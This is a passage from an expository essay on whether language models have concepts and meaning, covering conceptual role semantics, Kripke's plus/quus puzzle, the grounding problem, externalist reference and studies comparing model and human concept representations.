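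Block discusses a version of the theory, due to the philosopher Hartry Field, that only appears to close this gap. On Field's account, two sentences have the same role if they have the same conditional probability relative to every other sentence. Language models also compute conditional probabilities, but theirs concern which text comes next, whereas Field's concern how confident a thinker would be that one sentence is true, given another. The word "faked" is fairly likely to follow "The moon landing was", partly because so many people write about the conspiracy theory in order to reject it.

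Defenders can reply that the associations in the training data don't determine how a trained model uses them. If someone asks whether Felix the cat is an animal, "yes" is a likely continuation, but if she adds that Felix is a stuffed toy, the answer should change. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explains that a role includes the effects a thought would have as well as those it does have. To find a concept's role in a model, researchers therefore have to examine how the model's internal states would affect one another in a range of cases, including cases nobody has written about. Piantadosi and Hill agree that one can't determine what a model means from its architecture or training data. The objection is strong against simple co-occurrence counts like those for "two" and "wet", but whether it succeeds against a given language model is an empirical question.

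Text also leaves out part of a concept's role. In Block's definition, a concept helps to connect perception with action, and a system trained only on text neither perceives nor acts in the usual sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs some such connection, as when someone sees a cat and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for only some concepts. It seems more plausible that reference is optional for "perpetual motion machine" than for "banana". Block regarded conceptual role as an aspect or determinant of meaning, alongside a separate factor that relates thoughts to the world. On his view, the right role would not be enough for the full concept, so the last premise of the argument would be false.

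### Plus and quus

Another objection is that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and it is not obvious where a network of associations would get a standard of correctness. Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem for people in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the debate that followed.

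Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she ought to answer 5 to be consistent with what she meant before. All her earlier sums fit both operations, so they can't show which one she meant. The example uses 57 for convenience, but there will always be numbers a person has never added. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is absurd, but he asked what fact about her makes it false, even if she could remember everything she had ever done or thought.

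She might answer that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones, putting them together and counting the result. But she has used "count" only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can suggest a deviant meaning for "count" as well. She might also say that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity might help someone choose between two hypotheses about what she meant, but it doesn't explain what would make either of them true.

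Another answer is that she means plus because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach includes conceptual role theories, so the problem applies directly to the argument about language models. One difficulty it describes is that people make systematic mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 for 19 plus 19, her dispositions would imply that 28 is the right answer for what she means. Another is that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for any human brain to add.

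Simon Blackburn replied to the problem of finiteness by comparing people to a fragile glass. The glass would break if someone struck it on a planet of another star, even though nobody can take it there. Similarly, the woman might be disposed to give the sum of enormous numbers, though she will never get the chance. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without changing, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

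Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. People say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are of an ordinary kind. No further fact inside her is needed to settle what she means.

### Turning the puzzle into a test

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. A model's training data and any benchmark are both finite records of how people use words, so success on either is compatible with many rules. They propose testing whether a model can extract a rule from one case, apply it to others, and keep applying it as the cases get larger.

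One experiment used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. The problems in each pair had the same structure but different settings and numbers. For example, one was about a woman who sells the eggs left over after breakfast and baking, and the other was about a laboratory that sells the ceramic parts left over after testing. The model first wrote a formula for one problem, such as (a − b − c) × d, using letters that the researchers supplied. It then used that formula to solve the other problem.

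Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model got 86.9% right and the smaller one 72.0%. So models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark can still differ in their ability to form and use an abstraction.

The researchers also made the numbers harder. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 86.9% to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.3%. But Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 problems. It solved 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers and 90 with the hardest numbers. It had the right abstraction in all 191 cases, and much of the failure was in calculating with it.

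Another experiment gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Occasional slips would cause some decline, because a 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps. If the slips were independent and equally likely at each step, the score would fall to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, whereas the same calculation predicts about 25%, so its failure is much harder to explain by occasional slips.

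Qwen3-32B's written steps are more informative than its totals. The model got 90 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in its written steps for only 24 of them.

Barman and colleagues also report that models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six existing methods for improving performance on longer numbers often helped but did not prevent the collapse. These models behaved rather like a speaker who means quus, because they had learned something that agrees with addition on familiar cases but goes wrong on unfamiliar ones.

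The results don't support a general conclusion about language models. Barman and colleagues name only open models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the leading models of 2026, and they accept that tools or feedback on individual steps might extend the range further. Their tests also can't refute Kripke's sceptic, because each test adds only a finite number of cases. The tests still provide ordinary evidence about how a model generalises, which is useful even if the sceptic's puzzle can't be solved.

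### Whether people escape the puzzle

Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. If finite use and finite dispositions can't make it true that a model means addition by "plus", they can't make it true of a person either. Someone who uses the puzzle to deny that models have concepts needs to identify something else that people have and models lack.

Barman and colleagues suggest that people differ from models in the way Kripke's own solution describes. Other speakers continually correct a person and hold her to the rule, whereas a model's answers in a test are only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. But this contrast depends partly on using a test as the example. A person sitting an exam is also marked against a fixed set of answers. Outside tests, users correct models in conversation, and developers use people's judgements and verifiers to train them further.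 It may still matter that a speaker can ask others to justify their corrections and can correct them in turn, which a model in training can't do. Barman and colleagues themselves observe that a shared practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce them.

If the community does set the standard, a model's lack of an inner standard is no special defect. When a model writes that 68 plus 57 is 5, it is wrong by the standard of the people who use the word "plus", just as a child would be. But the fact that a model's answers can be right or wrong doesn't establish that it has the concept of addition, since a calculator's answers can be too.

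People and models can still differ in what they learn from a finite number of examples. A child who has learned to carry with two-digit numbers can usually add twenty-digit ones, given paper and enough time. If a model fails on the longer sums, the failure reflects what it learned and is separate from Kripke's puzzle, which would arise just as much for a model that never made a mistake.

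## Whether text alone can settle what words mean

A model could draw all the right inferences about bears, such as that they are mammals and that they like honey, without anything linking the word "bear" to the animals. The grounding problem is how to explain the way symbols come to stand for things outside the system of symbols. According to conceptual role semantics, some words can have meaning without such a link, but many philosophers think that meaning requires one.

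### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry sends her to more entries, and she never finds out what any of them is about. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents this as a reformulation of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but understands nothing. Applied to language models, Harnad's argument has three premises:

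1. A system trained only on text learns how symbols relate to other symbols.
2. Those relations do not connect any symbol to something outside the text.
3. A symbol means something to a system only if it, or the symbols that explain it, connects to something outside the text.

If all three are true, words mean nothing to the system.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it has nothing useful to say. Their argument has four premises:

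1. Learning what utterances mean requires learning what speakers intend to communicate by them.
2. Speakers mostly intend to communicate about things outside language.
3. Nobody can learn how words relate to those things without some access to the things.
4. A system trained only on text has access only to words.

So such a system can't learn what words mean, however much text it has. The bear example makes the argument vivid but is a poor test of it, because the octopus has overheard only two people, while a language model has usually read advice for hikers and can repeat it. Bender and Koller could accept that the advice is good and still deny that the model knows what the advice is about.

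Each of the main replies rejects a different premise. Piantadosi and Hill argue that some words can have meaning without connecting to anything outside language. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in a model's training data already have such a connection because the people who wrote them supplied it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that post-training can give a model a connection to the world that pretraining doesn't.

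The premise that models have access only to words is also less true than it was in 2020. Many systems now take in images and act as well as talk. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an agent that gets feedback on the words "file" and "delete" when it deletes a file and then cannot open it. This feedback is mostly more text, though, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. The book's authors know of no test of whether acting changes how a model represents such words.

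A few connections might also be enough to ground many words. The same book describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. The model could then use direction words they hadn't shown it, even when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It already had the relations between the words, so a few examples were enough for it to work out the others. Similarly, someone who learned what a few entries in the Chinese dictionary meant might work out many others. But the grid was also text, so the experiment did not connect "north" to the actual north.

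### A cap on recovering what a speaker meant

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) use mathematics to ask how often someone who sees only an utterance could work out what the speaker meant. They call the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C, which is everything else the speaker and listener share, such as the room they are in and what they have already said.

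Suppose a woman says "It's cold in here." She might want her listener to close the window, turn up the heating, lend her a jumper or leave with her, or she might just be remarking on the cold. That makes five possible meanings. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the five meanings were equally likely, the uncertainty would be about 2.3 bits. The average uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance has two parts:

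H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows both the sentence and the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. If the sentence alone leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty and the context removes 1.3, then 0.2 bits remain.

The cap on accuracy follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. After a reader has guessed, there are two things left to be uncertain about. One is whether the guess is wrong. The other is which of the remaining four meanings is right if it is, and four options leave at most 2 bits of uncertainty. So if e is the proportion of guesses that are wrong,

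1.5 ≤ H₂(e) + 2e

where H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is wrong. With k possible meanings, log₂(k − 1) takes the place of the 2. The smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is about 0.31, since H₂(0.31) is about 0.89 and 2 × 0.31 is 0.62. No reader of the sentence alone can therefore be right more than about 69% of the time. For a listener who knows the context, 0.2 bits replaces 1.5, and the cap rises to about 98%.

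The cap applies to any reader and any neural network, however much text the network was trained on, because processing can't extract information that the utterance doesn't contain. Even the best possible guesser may fall short of the cap. If three meanings had probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the uncertainty would also be 1.5 bits, but the best guesser would be right only half the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove a similar result for continuous meanings, such as colours, where a guess only has to be close.

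### Artificial languages, dropped pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell ran experiments to see how close real systems come to the cap they had proved. They first made up six languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols always meant the same thing, while the meaning of the other five shifted with the context. The languages differed in how often the shifting symbols occurred, so a symbol on its own revealed anything from nothing about the meaning to all of it. Small networks trained to guess meanings from symbols did better as the symbols became more informative, but never exceeded the cap.

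The researchers then turned to Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell which one they mean. For example, someone can ask a friend the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" The researchers used about 905,000 short lines of television subtitles. Each line had exactly one pronoun, stated or implied, and the speaker had dropped it in 20.3% of cases. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of six language models to identify the intended pronoun from twelve possibilities. Three of the models had also learned from images, but here they received only the subtitles.

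A simple rule that reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. The models did little better, and all stayed below a cap of about 93%. That cap is based on only thirteen forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for no pronoun. Other words in a sentence can also give clues, so a cap calculated from whole sentences could be higher. For example, someone asking about chewing gum probably means "you".

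The colour data came from a game in which a speaker described one of three colour chips and a listener tried to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The models received only the description, such as "darkish red", and had to estimate the colour to within 0.2 on a scale where each of three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1. All of them scored below the cap of 70%. The researchers estimated this cap using classifiers trained on the models' own activations, so it is not fully independent of the models' performance. The listeners had succeeded with the same descriptions because they could see the three chips, and "darkish red" is usually enough to pick out one of three.

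None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think leading models might come closer to the caps.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what anyone can recover from a single utterance, not from a long text. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model usually receives that conversation as input. If "It's cold in here" appears in a novel, the previous page may have mentioned an open window and a guest in a thin shirt. The surrounding text then supplies much of the context that the theorem treats as missing. It can't supply everything, because people omit what their listeners can see, but how much they omit varies between texts. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future research.

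This limit also applies to people. A fluent English speaker who finds "It's cold in here" on a scrap of paper knows what the sentence means, but she can't tell whether the writer wanted the window closed. So someone can know a language without being able to recover what a writer intended on a particular occasion.

The octopus's problem is different because it never gets any correct meanings to learn from. The theorem's cap applies even to a reader who knows exactly how utterances and meanings go together in general, and in the experiments the researchers trained their classifiers on the correct meanings. If every sentence in the islanders' language had only one possible meaning, the cap would be 100%, and the octopus would still not know what a bear was. An earlier result by Merrill and colleagues, which Cheng and Cotterell discuss, is closer to the octopus argument. It shows that in some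 languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out whether two expressions denote the same thing, though it doesn't follow that English is one of them.

The theorem has little bearing on an abstraction such as "prime number". The meaning of "97 is prime" hardly depends on context, and text can state exactly what "prime" means, which is a whole number greater than 1 that divides evenly only by 1 and itself. Harnad could still ask what connects "number" and "divides" to anything besides other words. The remark "That isn't fair" depends heavily on context, because a reader needs to know what happened. The theorem therefore limits how well a model can tell what a speaker is complaining about, but not whether it can learn what fairness is.

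### Inheriting reference

Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the grounding problem with externalism, a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind.

Their main example is a student, Luke, who reads in a single sentence that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

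Putnam's best-known example shows that reference can differ even when every inference is the same. On an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because they defer to people who know the difference.

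If this is right, a model's training data consist of words that people have already connected to things, not bare strings of symbols, and the connection holds whether or not the model has access to it. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they think models are more like Luke, because models interact through language in ordinary ways.

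In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also apply externalism to AI systems, but they think words can acquire their reference in several ways. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever find the standard accounts too focused on humans to apply to models without changes.

Under externalism, people can refer to things they know little about, which limits what the view can show about concepts. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. By the same reasoning, a model's phrase "prime number" might refer to primes even if the model couldn't tell that 91 isn't prime. Externalism might therefore answer the octopus argument on whether a model's words are connected to the world, but it wouldn't show that the model has the abstraction.

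### Whether reference requires intentions

Kripke thought that to inherit a name, a speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the people he learned it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark, his new use of it doesn't refer to the emperor.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models can't have the intentions needed to give their words meaning. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said seems false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence, they argue, nothing would determine which kind of bat it was about. They extend the argument to all words, since any set of marks could have had endlessly many interpretations.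 They accept that people can still learn true things from a model's outputs.

Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the initial vector. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so "bat" in a report of a cricket match can end up with a different vector from "bat" in a description of a cave.

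Their argument from randomness is harder to answer. A person usually knows what she wants to say and chooses among ways of saying it. A model chooses each token partly at random, and an early choice can lead to an answer that contradicts the one it would otherwise have given. If its answers to a question vary like this, it is doubtful that it meant any of them. But this is a matter of degree, and one can test it by asking the model the same question many times.

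Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention might be necessary to refer to things, but they think it would have to be very undemanding, since young children refer to things without thinking explicitly about reference or linguistic communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have an implicit intention of this kind.

Other philosophers argue that reference doesn't require intentions, as Millière and Buckner report. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can serve the same purpose. Kripke's condition was meant to ensure that people keep using a name as others have used it, and training a model to reproduce the patterns in its data also ensures this. Pepp (2025) rejects the condition altogether, citing cases in which people say a name involuntarily. She argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference.

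### Copied meaning and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine how much meaning mechanical copying can preserve. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what the biographer meant in the original.

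Language models often produce new sentences, which a photocopier never does, so Lederman and Mahowald consider some very simple programs that also produce them. One picks words at random from a collection of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but they argue that if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it would be an accident. Another program takes a sentence someone wrote and replaces the name in it. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which nobody has ever written. They count this sentence as false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of the original. Language models are sensitive to far more of the structure of their training data than this program is, so a lot of their new text could have derivative meaning in the same way.

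This explanation doesn't work as well for names that a model makes up. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters, calls its crooked tower "the Splinter" and later offers to make the Splinter taller. The name seems to refer to the tower, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training data, because the tower didn't exist until the model drew it.

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation for a model coining names is that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. They claim only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat coined names as some evidence for intentions. People who think intentions require consciousness will not be persuaded. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp suggests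 a middle position, on which coining a name requires only a basic ability to have a particular object in mind.

If a model formed an abstraction that no person had expressed and coined a word for it, the word could not inherit its meaning from people. It would have to get its meaning in some other way, such as from a definition in familiar words or from the word's role in the model's own reasoning.

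### Functions gained in post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on a model's internal states rather than its words. They distinguish five kinds of grounding that researchers often confuse, including sensorimotor grounding, which involves perception and bodily action, and referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it is about. They argue that the grounding problem for language models concerns referential grounding, so a model could solve it without a body.

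Millière and Buckner's solution relies on the selection-based theory of representation, under which post-training for accuracy could give internal states the function of tracking the world. They accept that next-token prediction does not look like the right kind of training, because it rewards a state for helping to predict text whether or not the text is true. But if people reward accurate answers, a state that tracks where Paris is would survive because it helps the model get facts about Paris right. A false answer about Paris would then count as an error about the world, even if it was very likely text.

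However, people can only reward answers that seem accurate to them. If they often prefer confident or flattering answers, training may select states that help the model please them rather than answer accurately. This is less of a worry when a program checks the answers. A program can test whether 91 is prime regardless of how convincing the answer sounds, so the argument is most plausible for mathematics and computer code.

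The argument also implies that if a base model and a chatbot made from it produced the same sentence, only the chatbot would have states that represent what the sentence is about. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does not distinguish between the two models, because the words in the base model's training data already have the right history.

### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being that had never perceived anything could still think, contrary to what much of this debate assumes. If he is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't show by itself that the model can't think or understand, though it might lack something else that thinking requires.

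Mandelkern and Linzen describe a less extreme case. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and is referring to Peano.

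This seems right, but unlike a language model, Izzy has a human brain, wants to get out, and learned by exchanging messages with people rather than by predicting text. Someone who thinks reference requires intentions can say that Izzy has them. The example gives good reason to think that a thinker needs very little perception to refer to things, but it doesn't show that text would be enough for every kind of learner.

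Mathematics is the subject that a being with no senses could most plausibly learn. It might discover numbers by counting its own thoughts, but it is hard to see how it could learn about physical things such as bears.

### Concrete and abstract words

The octopus argument is much stronger for "bear" than for "proof", because text can contain actual proofs but only descriptions of bears. Text also contains things to count, such as the words in a line, and even the octopus could count the pulses in its cable. So the premise that a learner limited to text has no access to what the words are about is false for some abstractions. A language model's access may be imperfect, because tokens don't always match words or letters.

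Inherited reference, by contrast, explains "bear" more easily than "seventeen." People could have pointed at bears and named them, but nobody could point at the number seventeen, and a number can't cause anyone to talk about it. Most people could defer to mathematicians about what "prime" means, but something still has to connect the mathematicians' word to primes, probably the definitions and proofs they use. An externalist account of mathematical words may therefore have to rely on conceptual role.

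| What meaning requires | What text alone gives for "bear" | What text alone gives for "prime number" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own contact with the thing | No meaning | Some meaning, if counting items in a text is contact with numbers |
| The right conceptual role | Most of the meaning, but not the links to perception and action | Almost all of the meaning |
| Membership of a community that uses the word | Reference to bears, if models can be members or if copying is enough | Reference to primes, if the community's own word refers to them |
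| The right intentions | No meaning, unless models can have intentions | No meaning, unless models can have intentions |
| States selected for carrying information about the thing | Nothing until post-training rewards accuracy about bears | Nothing until post-training rewards correct answers, which a verifier can check |

"Justice" falls between the two. People can point to examples, such as a rigged trial, but they disagree about many others, and there are no experts whose usage settles the matter. Much of the disagreement takes place in writing, so a model has access to the arguments themselves, but it has only descriptions of the trials and of what it is like to be treated unjustly in one.

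## How concepts in models compare with those in people

Researchers can test whether a model organises its concepts as people do without settling how its words connect to the world. If text passes on conceptual roles, a model trained on it should give much the same answers as people about which things are similar and what those things are like. Psychologists have collected these judgments from people for decades, and researchers can now ask models the same questions.

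### Comparing two sets of judgments

Researchers ask people to rate how pleasant the things named by a list of words are, say how similar two of them are, or pick the odd one out of three. They then ask a model the same questions, or calculate how similar its activations are for different words. They measure how well the model's results agree with people's answers, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the items in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

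Suppose people and a model rank all the pairs from spoon, fork, knife and sword, with 1 for the most similar pair:

| Pair | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoon, fork | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fork, knife | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| spoon, knife | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| knife, sword | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| fork, sword | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| spoon, sword | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, and there are 6 pairs, so

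ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.83

Comparing pairs in this way is called representational similarity analysis. It works even when the two systems have little else in common. For example, people's ratings on six scales and a model's vectors with thousands of entries both give a distance for every pair of words.

If a model has learned only from text, a high correlation shows that text contains enough information to recover much of the human arrangement. It doesn't show that people learned the arrangement from text, or that the model uses it in reasoning, which other experiments would have to test. A high correlation can also hide important disagreements. The model in the example scores 0.83 even though it places a knife closer to a sword than to a fork. Broad groupings can raise a correlation too, since a system that could only distinguish animals from tools would still match people's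 judgments about many pairs.

The size of a correlation also means little until we know how well people agree with each other. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.5, a model that correlates with each of them at 0.5 is doing as well as a person.

### Ratings of sensation and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings come from two existing collections. The first has ratings from 829 people, and the researchers used seven of its scales: how pleasant a thing is, how exciting, how much control it makes one feel, how large, how masculine or feminine, how concrete, and how easy to imagine. None of these scales concerns a particular sense or part of the body. The second has ratings from 3,500 people of how much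 they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For "flower", for example, the ratings cover how exciting flowers are and how much people experience them by smell or through actions with the torso.

The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They describe GPT-3.5 and PaLM as pretrained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini as pretrained on images as well. A model kept replying that it had no body, so they reworded the sensory and motor questions to ask how much human beings experience each thing.

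GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness and concreteness each had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human ratings. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.71 for concreteness. The correlations were weaker for ratings related to the senses and bodily action.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

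| What the scales ask about | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, Gemini and PaLM together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a particular sense nor a part of the body | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| The senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Bodily action | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

In ratings of vision, touch, and actions with the hands and arms, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than those people agreed with each other. Each person's ratings have quirks, so a model that predicts the typical answer can match a rater better than another rater does. GPT-4's higher agreement therefore needn't reflect greater knowledge of touch than people have.

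The researchers then compared whole patterns of ratings. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but a person's sensory ratings as a whole put pasta closer to noodles. On this measure, the two OpenAI models' average correlations with people were only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the seven other scales, but about 0.2 lower for bodily action. The two Google models did much worse on both, so all four models had a large gap for bodily action, but only the Google models had one for the senses.

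One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that people write less about movement. Recipe writers tell readers to knead the dough but seldom describe what the shoulders do. Xu and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of something like colour does.

To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how strongly each scale correlated with vision in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more on scales with stronger correlations, and this accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, but a general improvement wouldn't obviously favour scales related to vision. Touch was one of those scales, which suggests that images can teach a model something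 about how things feel.

Most of these models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent open model, did about as well as GPT-4 and had similar trouble with the senses and movement. The gap may have narrowed since, at least for vision, as training data have become more varied.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activations instead of asking for ratings. They gave a model some descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply the word. They took the model's activations after the new description as its representation of the concept. Using a description avoids the ambiguity of a single word like "bat".

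Most of their results come from the base version of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained only to predict text. It gave exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers also tried to mislead it by showing it the description in question paired with a random string of letters. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. So the model wasn't just repeating whatever word had last appeared with the description.

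The arrangement of the concepts was also quite stable. The distances between concepts after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the distances after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The researchers take this stability as evidence of abstraction, because the relations between concepts persist when the surrounding text changes.

The distances predicted human judgments fairly well, correlating at 0.78 with people's ratings on SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs rated for similarity. The correlation for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, was 0.46. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that vectors like FastText's mainly capture which words go together, while Llama's representations capture how similar the things named by the words are. This partly answers the objection that models learn only associations, though capturing similarity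 is not the same as making inferences.

In another test, people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people disagree with each other, the best possible score was about 68%. The model therefore got a little over halfway from chance to the best possible score. It did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. It did much better with graded features, such as how fast different animals are, where the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

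The researchers also used the representations to predict the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of the same objects, fitting a separate linear formula for each small region of the brain. The predictions worked in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. In the areas that handle the early stages of vision, representations based on people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity than the model's did, which fits the model's trouble with colour and texture.

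The brain results are striking for a model that had never processed a picture, but they don't show that the brain and the model represent objects in the same way. A fitted formula can use whatever information in the model's vectors helps predict brain activity and ignore the rest. If a brain region responds to animals and the vectors separate animals from tools, the formula can predict some of the region's activity.

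### Category boundaries and typical members

Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that many everyday categories have typical and less typical members. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used her data and data from a similar 1978 study to test more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

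They first used the k-means algorithm to group the items by the models' vectors, then compared the groups with the human categories. Their measure of agreement is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groups. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT, a 2018 model with only 340 million weights in the version they used, scored 0.60, and still older methods based on simple co-occurrence patterns did about as well as modern models. Grouping robins with sparrows therefore seems to take little more than counting which words occur together, as in the method that grouped "two" with "three".

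The models did worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. They conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

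That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. These correlations come from each word's vector before attention adds any context, which is a poor place to look for a concept. The layers that sorted the categories best did even worse on typicality, but there too the researchers looked for it only in the distance between two words. Although speed is different from typicality, the success of Xu, Zhang and colleagues with graded features suggests that better methods can find finer distinctions than this one did.

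Shani and colleagues also asked whether models compress categories as people do. Calling something a bird saves effort but loses the difference between a robin and a penguin. They scored a set of categories by adding two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

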